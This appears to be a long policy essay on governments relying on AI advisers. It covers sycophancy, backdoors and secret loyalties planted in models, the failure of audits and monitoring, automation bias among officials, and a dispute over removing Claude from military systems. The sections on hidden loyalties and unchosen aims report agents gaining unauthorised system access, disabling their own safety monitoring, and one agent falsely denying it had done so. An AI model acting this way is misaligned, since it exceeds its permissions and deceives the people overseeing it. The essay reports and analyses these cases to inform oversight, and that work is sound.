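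Lim thinks models tend to agree with users unless pushed to object. If so, a leader can easily get frank criticism by asking for the best case against a plan without revealing whose plan it is. Ulf Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite invited some criticism of this kind, and a nervous aide might find it much harder to answer honestly. Asking several models the same neutral question would be a further check.

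## Could a model serve aims other than the government's?

A model could serve someone else's aims, and researchers have built small models that do. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model in government use has a hidden loyalty, but most governments lack the access needed to run tests that could rule one out.

A developer or one of its employees could give a model divided loyalties, and so could a foreign state. Training could also leave a model with aims that nobody chose. (Flattery is a separate fault, since a flattering model at least favours its user.)

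### A developer or an insider

The simplest way to bias a chatbot is to change its standing instructions, hidden text that the product adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's maker, xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Ten months later, according to Time, Trump was asking Grok about his own presidency. Nothing suggests that Grok had a similar instruction by then, but Trump could not have told from its answers alone.

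Users caught this one because they could get Grok to display its instructions. A bias that comes from training is harder to find because it is spread across the model's parameters. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe several forms it could take. A model might lean towards an ideology on every subject. It might contain a backdoor, which makes it behave in a particular way when it meets a specific trigger. Or it might have a "secret" loyalty and act on it whenever an opportunity arises.

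In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behavior out of the models failed.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a loyalty to a politician into three sizes of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models were supposed to encourage extreme acts such as sabotage, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help that politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, they encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. In conversations about a different politician, they did so at most once in 100. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

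The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty from outside, as a government customer would have to, by questioning the models directly and by four other methods. None of the 3,150 answers to questions that didn't name the politician revealed the loyalty, even when the questioner knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the questions named the politician, up to 17% of the answers to direct questions revealed it. The figure was 3% or less for versions trained on data with a smaller share of planted examples.

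At a rate of 17%, thirty questions would produce about five revealing answers, so an auditor who suspects the right person would probably catch such a model, but one with no suspect would learn almost nothing. The auditor would also need an untampered copy for comparison, because when Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor every detail of the loyalty, the smallest *unmodified* model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

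Checking the training data worked much better. A second AI model, reading samples of the data, picked out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it raised more false alarms. A developer can run that check on its own data, but a ministry that buys access to a finished model can't. The models tested were also small and had an obvious fault. Training examples that taught a model to prefer its maker's products would probably look much more harmless than conversations about sabotage.

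Even a clean result would hold only until the vendor changed the model. (How much control a vendor keeps over a delivered model became a question for the courts in the Anthropic dispute.)

### A foreign state

A state can shape a model openly by regulating the company that makes it. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a rival government, but anyone can confirm the slant by asking DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square.

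A ministry should worry more about bias in work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws about 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an accidental effect of training the model to follow the party line, although it resembles a backdoor. A ministry can't tell which it is from the behaviour alone, but would have good reason to keep the model away from sensitive code in either case.

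A state may also be able to influence a model whose developer it doesn't control, by planting text on websites that developers are likely to collect for training. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion parameters, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. In their own tests, a model learned a simple backdoor from fewer than 1,000 examples but took far longer to learn loyalty to a politician. A state could therefore probably use planted web pages to sabotage a narrow task more easily than to make a model loyal to it.

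### Who would look for which loyalty?

An auditor who doesn't have the right suspect in mind will find little, so it matters who chooses the suspects. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the US executive branch will choose some suspects and avoid others.

The government has strong reason to check models for loyalty to an AI company, because a model that favoured its maker across thousands of government computers would harm the government. Military technical teams have just as much reason to look for foreign backdoors. But no official has a similar incentive to check whether a model is loyal to them or to the president who appointed them. According to Dillingham and colleagues, every institution now able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, and its evaluations are classified.

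The executive also has ways of obtaining such a loyalty. It awards contracts, including four that the Pentagon signed with AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It also decides on export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. The paper's precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove what it considered misinformation. An appeals court called this unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The executive may not even need to make an explicit demand, since a company might bias its model on its own initiative if it expects faster approvals in return.

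They want Congress to set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that government uses, and to publish the results where possible. Until then, they say, independent researchers should test the commercial versions, which many officials use anyway. Companies might welcome such testing because they could refuse an improper request by saying that outsiders would discover it.

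There is therefore a motive and a means for giving a model such a loyalty. The paper gives no example of a model that has one, but an independent check doesn't require an example, just as auditing a treasury doesn't require proof of theft. The proposed check has weaknesses. A team that reports to Congress also answers to politicians, and a majority from the president's party might not want it to investigate. Tests of the commercial version would miss anything added to a special government version, where a loyalty to an official would be most useful. Lamerton and Roger's results also suggest that a company could not credibly promise that auditors would find such a loyalty unless they saw its training data as well as the model's answers.

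A foreign evaluator could provide some independent scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before release and has no obvious reason to protect an American president. But it is part of a British ministry, so it doesn't offer Britain the same independence from its own prime minister.

### Aims that nobody chose

Even if nobody tampers with a model, training may not give it the aims its developer wanted. Developers reward results, so if a model sometimes scores better by ignoring a limit, training can strengthen that habit along with the useful ones. The habit may then persist in settings the developer never tried.

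In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other cases. In one, agents inside OpenAI gained unauthorised access over several days to systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself.

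Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, without any harmful intent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

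People disagree about whether such incidents reveal bad aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. An evaluation company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for telling Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later backed away from this claim. A misconfiguration can't explain the British case, because AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures other issues.

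In most of the known incidents, an agent went too far in pursuing an assigned task. None is a documented case of a model slanting its advice to a minister. The incidents therefore give more reason to worry about models built into government software than about a chatbot that a president consults. The false denial matters for both, because it shows that an office can't settle what a model did by asking it.

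A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. The incidents don't necessarily refute the first judgment, since a model can behave well almost always and still do serious damage in a few runs.

### An adviser with a good record

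Some people who study AI risk fear that a much more capable model with bad aims could steer officials without being unusually persuasive, though it would first have to earn their trust.

Suppose a minister uses such a model every day, and its advice is usually right. The few times she overrules it, things go badly, so she learns to follow its advice. The model also summarises what she reads, including the arguments against its own advice. Her staff, the think tanks and many of the voters who write to her use the same model. If it then misleads her on one important matter, perhaps by suggesting that a longtime aide is disloyal, much of what she reads and hears will seem to confirm it. She has no reason to treat this warning differently from the hundreds that proved correct. If she distrusts the model anyway, she may lose ground to rivals who still rely on it.

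Her mistake is to treat the record as evidence of loyalty. If she starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has a hidden aim, and a disloyal model would give the same routine answers as a loyal one, then after 1,000 good answers the probability of disloyalty is still 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. The record is good evidence of competence but no evidence of what the model would do in a rare case where its aims and hers conflict. Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious after one correct prediction, which suggests that a leader may gain confidence in a model without a long record.

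Sceptics reply that states have always had unreliable advisers. Experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and let their politics affect their advice, and politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. Democracies have survived the resulting bad decisions because leaders hear from rival advisers and can follow enough of the argument to choose between them. Developers are also unlikely to let their models promote arbitrary views on the most important questions.

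The two sides mostly have different systems in mind. If models remain comparable to good technical advisers, the precedent of human advisers is reassuring. If models become so much better than people that officials can no longer follow their reasoning, even many sceptics expect officials to be strongly tempted to defer to them. The sceptics would call this problem deference to a competent machine, while the other side calls it persuasion.

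They also disagree about how independent the advisers would be. A biased economist influences one ministry, and an economist elsewhere can contradict him. Dillingham and colleagues point out that offices in every branch of the US government use the same few models, so a slight bias in one model could affect thousands of documents at once. Competing models might expose each other's errors, unless they share the same fault or officials consult only one. In the Korean Cabinet dispute, people found contrary answers quickly, but they were looking for them.

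### What outsiders could verify in late 2026

The most detailed public case for a model's good behaviour comes from its developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent lesser faults from causing catastrophe. The report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a planted loyalty, as low, and covers it in a page or less. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

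Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

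This is a problem for governments because they want better models, and assurance that rests on limited capability weakens as models improve. The review also concerned catastrophe, so a model that nudged officials towards its maker's products could still pass such a review.

Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its next assessment, published in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public can't easily judge this. METR's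 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competing developers, which is a reasonable commercial motive, but a prime minister's office still has to rely on METR's judgment of evidence that the company keeps secret.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If she is right, an auditor could see everything a company has and still be unable to certify the model.

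Recent tests suggest that AI agents are also becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring usually means having a second model read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this possible weakened over several months of tests at UK AISI, some faster than they expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. An official who reads a chatbot's displayed reasoning therefore has some evidence of how it reached its answer, but less than the text seems to offer.

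If auditing and monitoring fail, investigators have to work out what went wrong from records that the vendor usually holds. Anthropic's first search of its own records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins. It then widened the search to some 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Few governments could run such a search themselves, and they may not learn promptly of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

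### What would a domestic model solve?

Some politicians want to use domestic models to avoid foreign influence. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and perform well. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models instead.

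A company can download open Chinese models and run them without sending its questions to China. Any slant in the models remains, but the company can study their parameters, which it can't do with a closed American model. In one exercise that Dillingham and colleagues describe, auditors found a planted goal only when they had both the parameters and the training data. Developers of open models rarely release the training data, so the company would usually have only the parameters.

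For most countries, the leading American models are also foreign. In July 2026 South Korea promised its citizens a free domestic chatbot within the year, to reduce reliance on foreign platforms and to help people who might otherwise miss out on AI, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). The plan is for the public, and President Lee still cited Gemini three months later.

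| Concern | What changes with a domestic model |
|---|---|
| A foreign company or government cuts off the service | Mostly solved, if the computing capacity is also under domestic control |
| A foreign company sees officials' questions | Solved if the model runs on domestic servers, though a foreign open model can run there too |
| A foreign state influences the developer | Much less likely if the developer trains the model from scratch |
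| Someone plants text on the public web | Little, since developers everywhere collect much of the same text |
| Training produces aims that nobody chose | Little, and a smaller developer may have fewer people looking for them |
| The country's own leaders put pressure on the vendor | Probably worse |

A "domestic" model may also be a foreign open model that a local company has trained further, or the company's own model trained on a foreign model's answers. Lamerton and Roger mention research in which traits passed from one model to another through data that looked innocuous. A government that wants independence from foreign developers would have to ask where the starting model and the training data came from, as well as where the company is based.

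A domestic model may also be weaker, so officials may keep using the foreign one on their phones. The domestic model could well be better than Gemini at Korean law, but someone would have to test that.

Of these problems, pressure from the country's own leaders is the hardest to fix by buying a domestic model. A domestic AI company may depend on its government for contracts, permits and subsidies, which would give it more reason than Google has to please the president. South Korea's opposition accused President Lee of getting a biased answer by asking Gemini a biased question. If the answer had come from a chatbot that his own government had promised the country, the opposition would also have had reason to suspect the chatbot of bias.

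## Do officials correct a system they distrust?

Officials correct some of a model's errors, but saying they distrust it doesn't reliably predict whether they will. People correct errors best when they know the subject, have time, and can see the evidence for themselves. A leader reading a one-page briefing may have none of these.

Governments nonetheless answer doubts about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. Albania's government says this about Diella, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. For the promise to protect anyone, that person has to notice that something is wrong, find out what is right, and be willing to overrule the model. A person can sign a decision without doing any of this. (Legal responsibility for the signature is a separate question.)

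### Too much deference and too little

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it. AlgorithmWatch quotes a paper that applies this distinction to policy evaluation, where an official may accept an AI's finding over contrary local evidence, or may not look for problems because the AI reported none.

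Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting output that is better than one's own judgment. Both have cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

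People tend to defer to AI more when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on medical professionals working in pathology. More experienced staff relied on the advice less, though this could also lead them to ignore good advice. People are more likely to resist a system's advice when they are confident in their own ability or have watched the system fail. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed humans. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

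### Civil servants, police officers and cadets

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Both groups followed it to about the same extent, so the researchers found no automation bias, meaning no greater deference to an algorithm than to a person. This result doesn't show that the civil servants resisted bad advice.

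In the second experiment, members of the public were more willing to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert.

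*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these can stop a bad recommendation if their intuition is right, but may not benefit from a good one if their intuition is wrong.

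Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or hostile planes. After most answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so switching was not always a mistake. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling knowledge and 16% for people who knew most. People with a little knowledge of AI may therefore defer to it more than people with none.

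These participants had answered only 53% of the practice questions correctly, and guessing would have got them about 50%. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about specialists.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. The researchers adjusted for this but couldn't rule out every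 other difference between the groups.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which is probably too high. It counts 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as there would be if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If so, some of the people counted as rejecting good advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

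Officials may be better than the general public at correcting a system on subjects they know well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. Many of those six used online workers, who had little reason to check the advice properly.

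### Expert users of language models

The closest experiments with language models tested doctors rather than officials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

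Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three affected cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

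A better display can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light would presumably help less when the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

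The advice in the aircraft experiments and the flawed advice in the medical trials was wrong about half the time. A good model in a ministry would be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials using a good model may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than participants in the experiments and trials did, though the model would make fewer errors.

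### Does stated distrust lead to checking?

Beck and colleagues found the clearest link between distrust and catching errors. They had 2,784 Americans check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected correct figures more often.

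Suspicion helped partly because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If a model errs once in 50 answers, an equally suspicious reviewer will raise mostly false alarms. Distrust is also no substitute for expertise. Participants caught 82% of the digit errors, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the right one themselves, as an official correcting a briefing usually would.

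Kahn and colleagues found that individuals' beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. As a group, the cadets doubted AI's accuracy more than the public did and followed its wrong advice less often, but their education could explain both differences.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with little trust in AI tended to switch their answers less after getting AI advice. But hearing that the AI had been extensively tested made less difference to them than to people who trusted AI more. They seem to have been reluctant to accept any AI advice, whether it was good or bad. That reluctance is useful only when the advice is wrong, and people can't know whether it is without checking.

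### Forty documents and one page

Participants in most of these experiments had both the advice and some means of checking it. In a leader's office, one person often has the advice and another has the means of checking it. Suppose a prime minister has to decide whether to close an old power station in March, and the file on it contains forty documents. In one of them, the grid operator writes that a new power line will replace the station's output. According to an annex, the line will not open until May.

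A model summarises the file in eight pages. It correctly reports that the grid operator expects the new line to replace the station's output, but leaves out the date. An analyst edits the summary and confirms that its figures and quotations match the documents. An adviser then cuts it to one page. The prime minister finds that page clear and approves the closure, and the country faces two months without enough power.

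| Reader | How they could catch the omission | Why they may assume someone else has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read the annex, or list what the decision depends on before opening the summary | The adviser knows the subject better and will see the draft |
| Adviser | Ask when the new line opens | The analyst had all the documents |
| Prime minister | Ask what could go wrong if the station closes in March | Two members of staff have already approved the page |

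The analyst, the adviser and the prime minister all read the page, but only the analyst has the documents open, so the other two are much less likely to catch the omission. If each reader had an independent 50% chance of catching it, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If the adviser and the prime minister each have a 5% chance instead, the total falls to about 55%. If the analyst also reads less carefully because two senior people will see the page after her, and her chance drops to 30%, the total is about 37%.

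A human summariser could also have left out the date, but she would have read the annex, which nobody in this office has done, and might have remembered the date when somebody mentioned March. The model could probably have supplied it if asked, so one good question at any stage might have prevented the mistake. AlgorithmWatch cites a similar warning from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that when officials pass chatbot answers up to ministers, nobody may consider the trade-offs or question why some principles took priority over others.

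Experiments that ask people to accept or reject a visible answer reveal little about this kind of failure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can protect faulty systems instead of the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. An agency can then defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it, without showing that the algorithm works or that the person catches its errors. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

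The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion piece Green co-wrote, which extends the warning to "meaningful" human involvement. One practical reason is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Green told the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

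A defender of oversight could reply that people's ability to catch errors varies. Many experiments that found automation bias used people with no stake in the task. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and warning lights improved doctors' scores. A better algorithm also wouldn't remove the need for human judgment, since somebody would still have to decide what closing the power station is meant to achieve. And having an overseer who catches half of a system's errors seems better than having no overseer.

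The last point holds only if the government would have used the system anyway. Suppose the old procedure made four serious errors a month and a new system makes ten. An overseer who catches half of the system's errors still misses five. If the ministry bought the system only because somebody would oversee it, the safeguard has left the public worse off by one serious error a month.

The rest of the reply is a good argument for better oversight, and Green could accept much of it. He doesn't propose removing the human. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and the public to review both before an agency adopts the algorithm. Results like those from West Point are a start, but a ministry would need similar results for its own staff and tasks.

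### How distrust fades

Even a sceptical office will find it hard to keep checking a model that is usually right. If an analyst takes an hour to check each summary, and one summary in 50 has a serious omission, she spends about 50 hours for each omission she finds, even if she never misses one, and her manager sees that 49 of those hours changed nothing. The office can reasonably check routine papers less often, but it may then get into the habit of checking important ones less often too.

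A few good answers may not be enough to start this process. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, seeing three correct figures at the start rather than three wrong ones did not change how participants checked later figures. But the task lasted minutes, and participants had to judge every figure. An analyst who uses the same model for a year can stop checking its answers without deciding to.

The staff may also become worse at checking. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues, without measurements, that a person who nominally oversees a system may gradually become less able to catch its errors. There is still little evidence that this happens to government officials, but it is plausible. Analysts learn to notice a missing date partly by reading whole files and being embarrassed by what they overlooked. A recruit who edits AI summaries from the first day gets much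 less of this practice.

Older colleagues could mask the loss for years. If experienced staff rely less on AI advice, as they did in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an office could lose its best checkers as they retire, even though its written procedures stay the same.

### A president who cannot do better

At a Federal Reserve event on 22 July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named three things that frightened him about AI: bad actors misusing it, AI taking over against people's wishes, and society coming to depend on systems it can't understand, without malice on anyone's part. As an example of the third, he asked what would happen if AI became so smart that the American president could not do better than follow its recommendation. He said following it might be the correct decision, but society would have handed over a significant part of its decision-making.

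Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, quotes these remarks in a Washington Times opinion piece (2025). He thinks the world may already have reached this point, and finds it ironic that OpenAI was offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 for a year.

Altman's scenario requires the model's recommendations to be better than any the president and advisers could produce. Models now forecast well-defined events about as well as the best people, but nobody has shown that they choose better policies. Which policy is better also depends on what the president wants. A model might estimate how many jobs a tariff would eliminate, but somebody has to decide whether the tariff is worth losing those jobs.

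Always deferring to a model makes sense only if the model is better on average and the president can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the president on 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the model is right in about 79% of those disagreements. A president who can't tell when the model is wrong does best to defer every time. One who could always tell, perhaps from private conversations that the model has no access to, would be right 97% of the time. The trial in Pakistan gives some support to the assumption that the president can't tell, since trained doctors often failed to overrule the model when they should have.

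The scenario also requires the president to follow advice he or she would otherwise have rejected, and there is less evidence for that. The Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched what they already thought. President Lee had apparently made up his mind before he published Gemini's answer. A leader with firm views may use even an excellent model mainly to confirm them. Staff are probably more likely than the leader to hand over decisions to the model without noticing, because they use it every day and choose what the leader reads.

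## How hard is it to stop using a model?

A government can take a chatbot away from office staff within days, but may need months to remove a model from military software. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and some blocked it the same day. The Department of War, which had built Claude into its classified systems, took about seven months and missed its own deadline. In the meantime it reportedly used Claude in a war with Iran.

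Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided it in August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also gives a mostly undisputed history of the relationship.

### How Claude got into classified systems

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Amazon's cloud service and Palantir, which makes data software for the armed forces. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, again through partner companies.

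The government then approved Claude for more uses. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude got the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. In July, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

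Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human intervention. Lin found no record of the department treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a term prevents the vendor from setting limits beyond those in law. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts.

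Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company objected to surveillance partly because the law was not written with AI in mind, so a lawful use might still reveal far more about Americans than legislators had expected. On weapons, he said the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people.

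The department's main objection to these exceptions was practical. A senior official told Axios that there was a lot of grey area about what they covered, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, a military customer's refusal is easy to understand.

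Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Making both threats makes sense as a bargaining tactic, but not as an assessment of Claude, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that the department needs it.

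Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no statutory power to impose that ban.

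Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's terms and then, under pressure from critics inside and outside the company, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. This suggests the department was willing to accept some restrictions, though the exact wording may have mattered to it.

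### Seven months of removal

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

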